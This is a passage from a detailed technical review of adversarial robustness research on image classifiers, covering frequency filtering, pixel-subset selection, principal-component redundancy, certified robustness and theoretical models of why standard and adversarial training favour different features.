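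The dependence on fine detail is also easy to create and remove. In another experiment, a DenseNet-121 learned from two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together. One copy contained the coarsest quarter of the coefficients, and the other contained the finest quarter, from the bottom right of the grid. The network classified 86.59% of coarse test images and 57.29% of fine ones correctly. After 30 more passes through the coarse copy alone, accuracy on the fine images fell to 10.01%, the level expected from guessing. The network had stopped using the fine detail, although this detail did not harm its accuracy on the coarse images. Another 30 passes through both copies restored accuracy on the fine images to 59.11%.

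### How small is the change?

In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe filtering as a very small shift of the data. They report an average ℓ2 distance between an image and its filtered version of 0.011 for the training images and 0.025 for the test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They compare these distances with an ℓ2 budget of 1, which they call the standard threshold for robustness on CIFAR-10. The longer *Hold me tight!* does not include these figures.

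These distances are hard to believe. A distance of 0.025, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.00045, or a ninth of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. Rounding the filtered images to 8-bit values would remove a change that small. It would also be very surprising if so small a change, not designed to fool the network, reduced accuracy from 93% to 27%. The average distances for the training and test images should be nearly equal, since both sets come from the same collection, but one is more than twice the other.

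A likely explanation is a mistake in the averaging. The ratio of the two figures, about 2.27, is close to √5 = 2.24, and there are five times as many training images as test images. This is what one would get by computing a single ℓ2 length for the differences of all images together and then dividing it by the number of images. For *N* images that each differ by a distance *d*, the calculation gives

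$$\frac{\sqrt{N d^2}}{N}=\frac{d}{\sqrt N}.$$

Multiplying by √*N* undoes it, giving 0.011 × √50,000 = 2.46 for the training images and 0.025 × √10,000 = 2.50 for the test images. Both results correspond to a change of about 11 brightness levels per value, a plausible amount for the fine detail of a photograph. Their agreement is strong evidence for this reading, though only a recalculation from the images could confirm it.

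If the typical distance is about 2.5, filtering is a large change by the standards of adversarial examples, five times the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. It is still hard to see because it affects only patterns that human vision is not very sensitive to. The asymmetry between the two kinds of training does not depend on the distance. But with a distance that large, the result shows only that a shift people hardly notice can break a network, not that a tiny random-looking one can.

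### Is the fine detail redundant?

The answer depends on how small the loss of accuracy without the detail must be for the detail to count as unneeded. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report a loss of about three percentage points, but this is a rough figure. When trained from scratch on filtered images and tested on the original ones, DenseNet-121 lost 3.4 points, VGG-19 lost 4.2 and ResNet-18 lost 4.6. The fine-tuned DenseNet-121 lost only 2.2. It had first learned from the full images, so its result does not strictly measure what a network can learn without the detail. But it hardly responded to high frequencies when tested, and its score suggests that the coarse content is enough for almost 91% accuracy if training finds the right weights.

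These losses look larger as a share of the errors. DenseNet-121 misclassified 7.0% of the test images after training on the originals and 10.3% after training on filtered ones, an increase of nearly half. Errors rose by about 40% for VGG-19 and 46% for ResNet-18. Yin and colleagues found an even larger effect in a more accurate network. They applied a low-pass filter to its inputs during both training and testing. The filter kept a 15-by-15 square of Fourier coefficients, so its cut-off was close to that of the DCT filter. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.26% to 92.35%, which means the number of errors roughly doubled.

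Still, the finest quarter of the coefficients was enough for 57% accuracy in the experiment with two filtered copies. The removed coefficients include this quarter, so they must contain at least as much information about the class, yet removing them lowers accuracy by only a few points. Most of that information is therefore redundant, and the extra errors come from the small part that is not. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call it an open question why a network uses high frequencies on CIFAR-10 if they are clearly not needed for good accuracy. The extra errors partly explain this, since training favors anything that reduces error, but they do not explain why the network comes to depend on the detail so heavily.

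Wang and colleagues found a similar overlap when they trained a ResNet-18 on low-frequency images and tested it on the originals. Accuracy was 61.67% when the training images kept only the frequency coefficients within a radius of 4 around the lowest frequency, about 5% of the total. It rose to 71.54% with a radius of 8, 75.16% with 12 and 77.14% with 16, so each increase in radius added less than the one before. Networks trained on the complementary high-frequency images scored between 9% and 20%. These low scores do not show that the high frequencies are uninformative, because Wang and colleagues tested the networks on complete images, which contain low-frequency content that was missing from the training images.

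### Blur, fog and contrast

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that removing redundant detail from training images is an efficient way to prepare networks for shifts in the data. Yin and colleagues test this idea more broadly on CIFAR-10-C, an existing set of test images altered in 15 ways. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity. The high-pass filter in the last column removes only the lowest Fourier frequencies.

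| Test images | Standard network | With low-pass filter | With high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Average of all 15 alterations | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

Blur and pixelation mostly damage fine detail, and the network that could not use fine detail performed far better on images altered in these ways. This supports the explanation for the failure on filtered images, using alterations that resemble those real cameras produce. But the same network did worse on fog and low contrast, which mainly change low frequencies. Discarding fine detail thus makes a network depend more on coarse content, so it becomes more vulnerable to changes in that content.

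Frequency alone also does not fully predict how well a network handles an altered image. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as the fog alteration. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise has the same frequencies as the fog in the same average amounts, but they are arranged differently, and the network evidently responds to the arrangement.

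### Are non-robust features always fine detail?

When Yin and colleagues decomposed PGD perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, they found that those against a standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, whereas photographs have proportionally less high-frequency content. This is consistent with the even margins, since a network that depends on every band can be attacked through every band. Several researchers have proposed JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as a defence, on the assumption that adversarial perturbations consist of high frequencies. Yin and colleagues list these proposals among the unsuccessful defences. An attacker who faces a filter can search for perturbations among the low frequencies that it lets through.

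The evidence for coarse fragile patterns is even clearer on ImageNet, where standard networks have their smallest margins at low frequencies. An attack confined to those frequencies therefore needs to change the image less than one confined to fine detail. When the useful information in a dataset is coarse, the fragile patterns can be coarse too.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gives a similar result. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and recorded the perturbations that PGD produced. Throughout training, nearly all of the perturbations' strength was in the low frequencies. When the team repeated this on the images with swapped frequencies, the perturbations moved to the high frequencies, so they follow the informative content of the data.

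Wang and colleagues link fine detail more closely to adversarial examples. They point out that if filtering an image changes a network's correct answer, the network cannot be robust on that image at any budget larger than the distance to the filtered version. This is true by definition, but it rarely applies at the usual budgets. If the typical distance is about 2.5, most filtered images lie far outside a budget of 0.5 or 1, and failing on them is a different weakness from the one that attackers exploit.

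The loss in accuracy also suggests that many non-robust features lie outside the fine detail. DenseNet-121 lost 3.4 points when trained without high frequencies, but 10.1 points when trained adversarially at a budget of 1. The adversarially trained network had 82.90% accuracy on unaltered images. Some of the larger loss may come from the difficulty of adversarial training. The rest would have to come from useful low-frequency patterns that a network must give up to withstand the attack.

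## How much of a CIFAR-10 image can be removed?

Besides filtering images by frequency, researchers have removed information by masking pixels, keeping only certain directions in the space of pixel values, and dropping units from a network's last layer. They can then either test an already trained network on what is left or train a new network on it, and the two methods often give opposite results.

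### Selecting pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the fewest pixels on which a CIFAR-10 network stays confident. Their method, backward selection, runs as follows:

1. Take a trained network and an image, and note which class the network predicts.
2. Mask one pixel by setting its three colour values to the dataset's average, record the network's confidence in that class, and restore the pixel. Do this for every pixel that is still visible.
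3. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowered the confidence least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is masked, keeping a record of the order.
5. Put the pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches 99%.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a full run takes about 525,000 evaluations of the network. For three network designs, the subsets from step 5 averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. These averages cover only the images that the network initially classified with at least 99% confidence, which were 78% to 90% of the test set.

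For their main experiments, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that came last in the order of removal, about 51 per image, and masked the rest in all training and test images. For comparison, they made a version that kept a random 5% of the pixels in each image. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full, tested on selected 5% | Trained on full, tested on random 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
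|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

Four people classified 100 of the selected pixel subsets and got 19.2% right on average. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network is confident about an image in which people can find nothing meaningful.

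The selected pixels depend heavily on the network used to select them. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from different starting weights, classified fewer than 30% of them correctly. Even a single network can classify an image correctly from many different subsets. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image, but breaking ties between equally dispensable pixels at random moved the clusters to the centre.

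Backward selection therefore resembles an adversarial attack, because it searches a huge number of altered images for one that keeps a particular network's confidence high. High confidence on the result is weak evidence that those 51 pixels matter in the intact photograph. Carter and colleagues instead base their argument on the new networks, which learn from the subsets and then do well on test images. They argue that the subsets must therefore contain real statistical patterns of CIFAR-10.

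### Does the choice of pixels reveal the class?

A new network could also learn the class from the positions of the selected pixels. Suppose backward selection tends to keep pixels near the top when the predicted class is "airplane" and near the bottom when it is "ship". The network could then learn to predict the class even if every kept pixel were white and every masked pixel black.

In closely related experiments, the masks themselves reveal information about an image's class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) examines methods that rank pixels by their importance to a network. A CIFAR-10 classifier that received only the masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that when masks and labels are correlated, retraining cannot measure how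 much information the masking has removed.

As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the selection on the class that the network predicted, not the correct class, so the subsets could not reveal the correct class for images that the network misclassified. But the prediction is right for more than nine images in ten, so a subset that reveals the prediction nearly always reveals the correct class too.

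Their own results suggest that the new networks recover the old network's predictions. The next table shows the accuracy of networks of each design when trained on subsets selected by a network of another design. Accuracies are in per cent and were measured on test subsets selected by the same network that selected the training subsets.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
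|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

A new network's accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than on its own design. ResNet20 scores 92.52% when trained on complete images but 94.88% with the 5% of pixels (51 per image) that ResNet18 selected. Those pixels cannot contain more information about the class than the full image, so the extra accuracy must come from ResNet18, which selected pixels in both the training and test images to support its own predictions.

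This is distillation again, in a stronger form than in the relabelling experiments. Ilyas and colleagues tested their new networks on untouched photographs, which contained no information from the source network. On such photographs, the three networks trained on selected subsets scored only 21.0%, 20.9% and 41.6%. Carter and colleagues note that complete images look nothing like the sparse ones these networks were trained on, so low scores are to be expected. But the same is true of the networks trained on random subsets, which scored 38.7%, 26.1% and 25.7%, no worse overall.

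The random subsets are better evidence of redundancy because the pixels' positions are unrelated to the class. A new network given 51 randomly placed pixels from each image can classify half of the test images correctly, five times as many as by guessing. When Carter and colleagues masked only a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, ResNet18's accuracy fell by one point, to 94.15%.

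ImageNet shows the same pattern. An Inception v3 network reached 77.2% accuracy on full images, 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels, and 64.5% with a random 10%. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses, was slightly higher with random pixels than with selected ones (85.4% against 83.7%). Selected pixels point strongly to a single class, so they help little when that class is wrong.

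Carter and colleagues also ran the selection on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ budget. It too was at least 99% confident on sparse subsets that look meaningless, and they conclude that adversarial robustness alone does not prevent overinterpretation. They show example images but report no accuracy or average subset size, so we can't tell whether the robust network needs more pixels than a standard one. The finding is consistent with the network's robustness, because masking 95% of an image changes it far more than the training budget allows.

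### Directions in which images vary little

One can also remove directions in the space of all 3,072 pixel values, rather than individual pixels. Principal component analysis finds suitable directions from the images. The first principal component is the direction along which the images vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

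If two neighbouring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.96, their first principal component is (0.71, 0.71). It measures their shared brightness and accounts for (1 + 0.96)/2 = 98% of the variance. The second, (0.71, −0.71), measures the difference between the two pixels and accounts for the other 2%. In whole photographs, the first components are likewise broad patterns of light and colour, and the last are mostly fine detail.

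Goh's linear features for separating trucks from frogs are directions of this kind. For such a direction, the formula for correlation under attack becomes very simple. If the images have a standard deviation of λᵢ along direction *i*, then under an ℓ2 budget of ε

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} y f_i(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y f_i(x)\,]-\frac{\epsilon}{\lambda_i} .$$

Goh plotted each direction's usefulness (its correlation with the label) against its robustness (λᵢ), both on logarithmic scales, and found no directions that were both useful and fragile. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the formula gives a negative correlation under attack for any direction with a standard deviation below ε.

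But a linear feature along a single direction is a very weak classifier, and a deep network can combine thousands of directions. Prach and Lampert (2024) tested how well this works in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They projected the CIFAR-10 training and test images onto a chosen set of components, converted the projections back into images, and trained two convolutional networks on them, one standard and one designed for robustness. The table gives their results in per cent.

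| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | Robust network, certified accuracy on training images | Robust network, certified accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone classifies 85% of test images correctly. A network trained on only the first 512 components gets 91% right. Both networks must therefore be right on at least 76% of the test images, so for most images either set of components is enough to identify the class, even though the two sets have no components in common.

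Removing the low-variance components lowers the robust network's robust accuracy by one point, while removing the first 512 components, the high-variance group, eliminates it. Both groups are therefore redundant for ordinary accuracy, but only the low-variance group is redundant for robust accuracy.

Large variation does not guarantee useful information either. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance, but the standard network trained on them classified 99% of its training images correctly and only 43% of the test images. Adding components 513 to 3,072 raised its test accuracy to 86%, but raised the robust network's certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

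Prach and Lampert left out components 17 to 512 in this test to imitate an artificial task in which an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of several large values, all +1 or −1. One further value equals the label times a tiny constant. A standard classifier needs only the tiny value. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and it can only guess for combinations missing from its training data. A perfect robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of large values.

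### What "robust" means in this test

Prach and Lampert did not attack their networks. They calculated certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a mathematical guarantee rules out every perturbation within the budget. The guarantee comes from the network's design. Their robust network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its list of class scores *g*(*x*) never moves further than the image does. The gap between two scores can then change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so the answer is safe if

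$$g_y(x)>\max_{c\ne y}g_c(x)+\sqrt2\,\epsilon .$$

The ℓ2 budget was 36/255, about 0.14, so the correct class has to lead by 0.2. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under PGD is an upper bound. The 35% certified accuracy is therefore not comparable with adversarial training results, which also mostly use larger budgets.

The 9% in the table is a lower limit, so it does not rule out a robust classifier that uses the low-variance components. This network did worse than one that gave every image the same label by a wide margin, which would have a certified accuracy of 10%.

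Prach and Lampert attribute the failure to the small size of the signal. The signal is small as a share of the total variance, but a rough calculation shows that it is large compared with the attacker's budget. CIFAR-10 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is about 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. Components 513 to 3,072 hold 2% of that, or 3.8. The part of an image in these directions therefore has a typical length of √3.8, or about 2, and an attacker with a budget of 0.14 cannot come close to erasing it.

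But this length is spread over 2,560 directions, with an average standard deviation of about 0.04 in each. By Goh's formula, a budget of 0.14 lowers the correlation of such a direction by 0.14/0.04 = 3.5, enough to reverse any such correlation. A typical direction among the first 16 has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the same budget lowers its correlation by only 0.05. An attacker only has to shift the few combinations of fine detail that the network responds to, rather than erase the detail.

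The last 1,024 components are a more extreme case, with 0.02% of the variance and therefore a typical length of 0.2, not much more than the budget. A standard network still reached 39% accuracy on them, but the robust network could not certify even its training images.

### Redundancy across subspaces

The result does not depend on using principal components. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, divided images into bands by principal components, by Fourier frequency, and by wavelets, which are short wave patterns confined to one part of the image. They trained a separate network on each band. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about the same for all Fourier bands and for all wavelet bands. It fell across the principal-component bands but was still 20% in the last one, twice the accuracy of random guessing.

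The methods gave different results because each band of principal components contained the same number of directions, so later bands had less and less variance, whereas higher frequency bands contain more patterns, which partly makes up for each pattern being weaker. On ImageNet, every frequency band gave more than 60% accuracy, including one in which people could not recognise the pictures. Even randomly chosen sets of frequencies were informative.

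To check whether the bands contain the same information, Ramesh and colleagues used partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two bands *X*₁ and *X*₂ together give about the label *Y* into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+S+U_1+U_2 .$$

*R* is redundant information, which either band provides alone, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are each unique to one band. *S* is synergy, information which only the two bands together provide. If two bits both equal the label, they have one bit of redundant information. If the label indicates whether the two bits differ, neither bit alone helps predict it, and the one bit of information is all synergy. For CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues found much redundancy and synergy but little unique information outside the first components.

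That last finding is weaker than it looks. They assumed that images and labels together follow a bell curve, which they admit may be a poor approximation for class labels. Under this assumption, the redundant part is

$$R=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\} .$$

All the information in the weaker band then counts as redundant, so its unique information is zero by definition. The accuracies of networks trained on separate bands, or on Prach and Lampert's two groups of components, are better evidence because they don't require such an assumption.

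The two papers also disagree about how much of the variance the components account for. Ramesh and colleagues state that the first five components of CIFAR-10 account for 90%, which is impossible if the first 16 account for 72%. They may have calculated the 90% without subtracting the average image from the data, which would make the first component's share much larger.

In a conference abstract of the same title, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2025) suggest that natural tasks might be so redundant because animals learn them gradually. An animal starts with features poorly suited to a task and improves them as it learns. The task has to be feasible at every stage, so almost any set of features must capture evidence for it. This is a conjecture about which tasks animals and people take up, and the experiments do not test it.

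### Redundancy across units

Redundancy inside a network is separate from redundancy in an image, since many units can respond to the same pattern. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured it in networks trained on ImageNet. They froze each network, randomly picked some of the units in the last layer before the class scores, and trained a linear classifier to label CIFAR-10 images from the values of those units. With a fifth of a ResNet-50's 2,048 units, the classifier's accuracy was within 5% of its accuracy with the whole layer. Which units they picked made very little difference.

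They define the degree of this redundancy as

$$DR=1-\frac{k}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of units in the layer and *k* is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that reaches, on average, a set share of the whole layer's accuracy. With the share set at 90%, the value for CIFAR-10 was 0.90 for a ResNet-50, so about 205 units were enough. It was 0.80 for a ResNet-18 and 0.70 for two vision transformers.

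These values depend on the task as well as the network. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same ResNet-50 needed half of its units. A layer that can distinguish the thousand classes of ImageNet has many more units than it needs to distinguish ten. The redundancy also shrank when Nanda and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with a narrower last layer. When that layer had only eight units, nearly all of them were necessary. Dropping units reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes.

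An adversarially trained ResNet-50 could lose more of its units than a standard one. This fits the idea that such a network has fewer features to represent, so the same number of units can hold more copies of each. It also shows that redundant units are different from non-robust features, because the more robust network had more redundant units even though adversarial training discourages it from using non-robust features.

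### Sufficient information and used information

Ramesh and colleagues also trained networks on complete images and tested them on one band at a time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped to chance when the first principal components were missing. On ImageNet, accuracy dropped to 0.1% without the frequencies below 30, although a network trained only on frequencies from 30 to 45 reached 65%. They conclude that networks mainly use high-variance directions and largely ignore the rest.

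The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion but not the second. A network that combines two kinds of evidence may fail when it loses either one. Showing that it ignores fine detail requires removing that detail and checking that its answers stay the same. When low-pass filtering removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, DenseNet-121's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%. The claim is more plausible on ImageNet, because networks trained on it have large margins at high frequencies.

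A trained network may also fail on an altered image because the image is unlike anything in its training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers retrain networks on images with pixels removed, despite the extra computation. For example, standard networks scored 10% on Carter and colleagues' random subsets of pixels, although the pixels contained enough information to score 50%. This result doesn't show whether a standard network uses that information when it classifies the whole image. Small changes to an otherwise intact image, like those used to measure margins, are a better test of which information a network uses.

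The distinction matters because the robust feature hypothesis makes both kinds of claim. The first is that photographs contain useful, fragile patterns, which is a claim about sufficient information. Prach and Lampert's 85% supports it in a way that the relabelling experiment could not, because no source network selected the patterns for the new one. The new network learned them from correctly labelled photographs after a projection that does not use the labels. The second claim is that standard classifiers rely on such patterns, which is a claim about use. A network trained on complete images could in principle reach 91% using only the first 512 components, so the sufficiency of the low-variance directions does not by itself explain why that network is vulnerable.

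## Why does standard training pick non-robust features, and what does adversarial training change?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left open why CIFAR-10 networks depend on fine detail when the coarse content of an image is nearly enough to classify it. Part of the answer is that an ideal statistical learner would also use the detail, because a small but very consistent pattern is good evidence about the class. It would give such a pattern a large weight even when other patterns are already enough to classify most images. This does not explain why networks fail so badly without the detail, which may have more to do with the order in which they learn patterns.

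### Two bell-shaped classes

Ilyas and colleagues study a task in which each image is a point drawn from one of two bell-shaped clouds, centred at *μ* for class +1 and at −*μ* for class −1. Both clouds have the same covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner picks the *μ* and Σ that make the training data most probable, and then classifies a new point *x* as

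$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

If the directions vary independently, each one gets the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², its mean divided by its variance.

For example, a coarse direction with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 is as informative as a fine direction with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. Either direction alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time, and a classifier that uses both is right 92.1% of the time. Each direction's weight is its mean divided by its variance, which is 1/1 = 1 for the coarse direction and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the fine one. The fine direction needs the larger weight because its values are so small.

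The large weight also makes the classifier easier to attack. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.2, nearly all along the fine direction, can shift the score by 0.2 × √(1² + 10²) = 2.01. The average score for class +1 is 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so accuracy drops to about 50%. At this budget the fine direction is a useful, non-robust feature, since its correlation with the label falls from 0.71 to −0.71. The coarse direction's correlation falls only from 0.71 to 0.57.

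In this model, a direction's weight does not depend on how well the other directions predict the class. Suppose the coarse mean is 3 instead of 1. The coarse direction alone then gives 99.87% accuracy, and adding the fine one raises this to 99.92%. The fine direction is now almost entirely redundant, but it still has a weight of 10, compared with 3 for the coarse one. The centre of each class lies 3 units from the boundary of a classifier that uses only the coarse direction, and 0.96 units from the boundary of one that uses both. Adding the fine direction therefore cuts this distance by about two thirds and raises accuracy by less than 0.06 percentage points. Standard training still uses the fine direction because the loss it minimises does not measure distance to the boundary.

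This explains why a network would be sensitive to detail it hardly needs, but not why DenseNet-121's accuracy collapses on filtered test images. In the model, setting the fine value to zero only lowers accuracy to 99.87%, because the coarse direction has kept its proper weight.

### Adversarial training in the same model

Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget leaves the estimate of *μ* unchanged and replaces the covariance with

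$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, and 1/λ grows with the budget, roughly as its square root when the budget is small. The theorem applies to budgets up to some limit and to a slightly simplified training problem, which approaches the exact one as the number of dimensions grows.

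With an illustrative 1/λ of 0.1, the variance of the coarse direction rises from 1 to 0.5 + 0.1 + √(0.1 + 0.25) = 1.19, and the variance of the fine direction rises from 0.01 to 0.005 + 0.1 + √(0.001 + 0.000025) = 0.137. The classifier's variance for the fine direction is now almost fourteen times the true value, and the weights change from (1, 10) to about (0.84, 0.73). The table compares accuracies in per cent, again with a coarse mean of 1 and an attack of length 0.2.

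| Classifier | Weights (coarse, fine) | Unaltered points | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 10 | 92.1 | 49.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.84, 0.73 | 86.1 | 79.4 |
| Coarse direction only | 1, 0 | 84.1 | 78.8 |

The adversarially trained classifier keeps a reduced weight on the fine direction and does slightly better, with and without an attack, than a classifier that ignores that direction. An adversarially trained network may likewise still use some fragile evidence, so its accuracy may not equal the accuracy achievable with robust features alone.

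Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's ℓ2 budget treats all directions alike, whereas the learner measures each change against the natural spread in that direction. If the attacker pays a penalty for large perturbations, instead of facing a fixed limit, the attack raises the standard learner's loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d,$$

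where *C* sets the penalty, *d* is the number of dimensions and "tr" adds up the diagonal entries. With *C* = 200, the increase is 3.01 for variances of 1 and 0.01, but only 0.04 if the two directions share the same total variance equally.

The model also suggests why perturbations against robust networks tend to look meaningful. The most damaging perturbation is parallel to the weight vector. With standard training, the weights (1, 10) are at 79° to the line between the two class centres, so the perturbation hardly moves a point towards what a person would recognise as the other class. Adversarial training reduces the angle to 35°, so the perturbation moves the point more directly towards the other class.

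Adversarial training lowers accuracy by six percentage points in this example, but whether it lowers accuracy at all depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Training with standard losses still produces an accurate but fragile classifier there, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result for linear classifiers whose inputs are divided into blocks that differ in usefulness and robustness. Training can defend some directions without any loss of accuracy, but defending others lowers it.

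### A race between features

The learner in the Gaussian model finds the best weights for all directions at once, but a network adjusts its weights in many small steps, and the features it learns early affect what it learns later. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse this process for images made of patches. Each class has a robust pattern, which appears strongly in a few patches, and a non-robust pattern, which appears faintly in many. Li and Li compare the robust pattern to a cat's ears and the non-robust one to the texture of its fur.

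Their network has two layers and responds to weak inputs in proportion to the cube of their strength. Let *A* be the weight that the network has given the robust pattern so far and *B* the weight of the non-robust one. Early in training, each step changes them by roughly

$$\Delta A\propto(1-p)\,A^2\sum\alpha^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto(1-p)\,B^2\sum\beta^3 ,$$

where α and β are the strengths of the two patterns in the patches that contain them and *p* is the probability that the network gives the correct class. In a simulation by Li and Li, one patch contains the robust pattern at strength 2 and fifteen contain the non-robust pattern at strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 and 15 × 1³ = 15, so *B* grows faster. Since each weight's growth depends on its own square, the lead widens. Once *B* is large enough for the network to be confident, *p* is close to 1, the factor 1 − *p* is close to 0, and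 *A* stops growing while it is still small.

This could explain the result that the Gaussian model leaves out. If DenseNet-121 became confident early in training by using fine detail, further training would have done little to improve its use of coarse content, and it would fail once the detail was gone. On MNIST, networks may have learned coarse content first, which would explain why they did not use informative high frequencies. Nobody has shown that learning happens in this order in either case. One could test this directly by measuring how well a network classifies coarse-only and fine-only images at each stage of training.

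Adversarial training changes which pattern the network keeps learning. In the simulation, the attacker can change each value by 1.2, which is enough to cancel the non-robust pattern but only reduces the robust one from 2 to 0.8. The network still learns the non-robust pattern first, and it reaches perfect accuracy on unaltered data while its robust accuracy is zero. The attack can do more damage through *B* as *B* grows, so *B* eventually stops growing. *A* continues to grow, and robust accuracy begins to rise after about 150 passes through the data. Li and Li prove the outcomes of both standard and adversarial training for their network, with a one-step attack in the adversarial case.

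The theorem depends heavily on how common and how strong the patterns are. If the robust pattern in the simulation had a strength of 3, its sum would be 27, and standard training would favour it. Li and Li assume that the faint patterns have the larger sum, and support this assumption with illustrations of real images.

They also tested the prediction on CIFAR-10. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild the images from the features of a standard and an adversarially trained network, and recorded how well a WideResNet-34-10 classified each version during training. They report that the WideResNet mainly learned non-robust features under standard training, while adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones. But Springer and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 did better on images built from robust features at an ℓ2 budget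 of 1/2 than on images built from another standard network's features. The two experiments used different networks and budgets, and these choices may affect which kind of feature ranks higher.

### Simplicity

Other researchers argue that standard training favors features that are easy to learn. Gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest rule that fits the training data, and Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this simplicity bias makes networks fragile. Also in 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found on artificial datasets that when two features predict the label equally well, a trained network mainly represents the one that was easier to read out from the untrained network.

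These findings fit the idea of a race between features, but they cannot explain why networks use fine detail on CIFAR-10 without an independent measure of which features are simple. A fixed preference for high frequencies is unlikely to be the reason, because when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in the images, networks mostly used the information at its new frequencies.

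### A fragile mixture of robust features

Gradient descent can also produce a fragile classifier from features that are all robust. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data that form *k* clusters in *d* dimensions, with about half of the clusters in each of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √*d*. The paper proves that gradient descent makes every unit in a two-layer network respond to roughly the sum of all the centres in one class, even though a network could learn to recognise each cluster separately.

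The sum classifies unaltered data almost perfectly. But an attacker can move against all the centres of one class and towards all those of the other at once. A point at a cluster centre has a score of *d*, and the difference between the two sums has length √(*kd*), so the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

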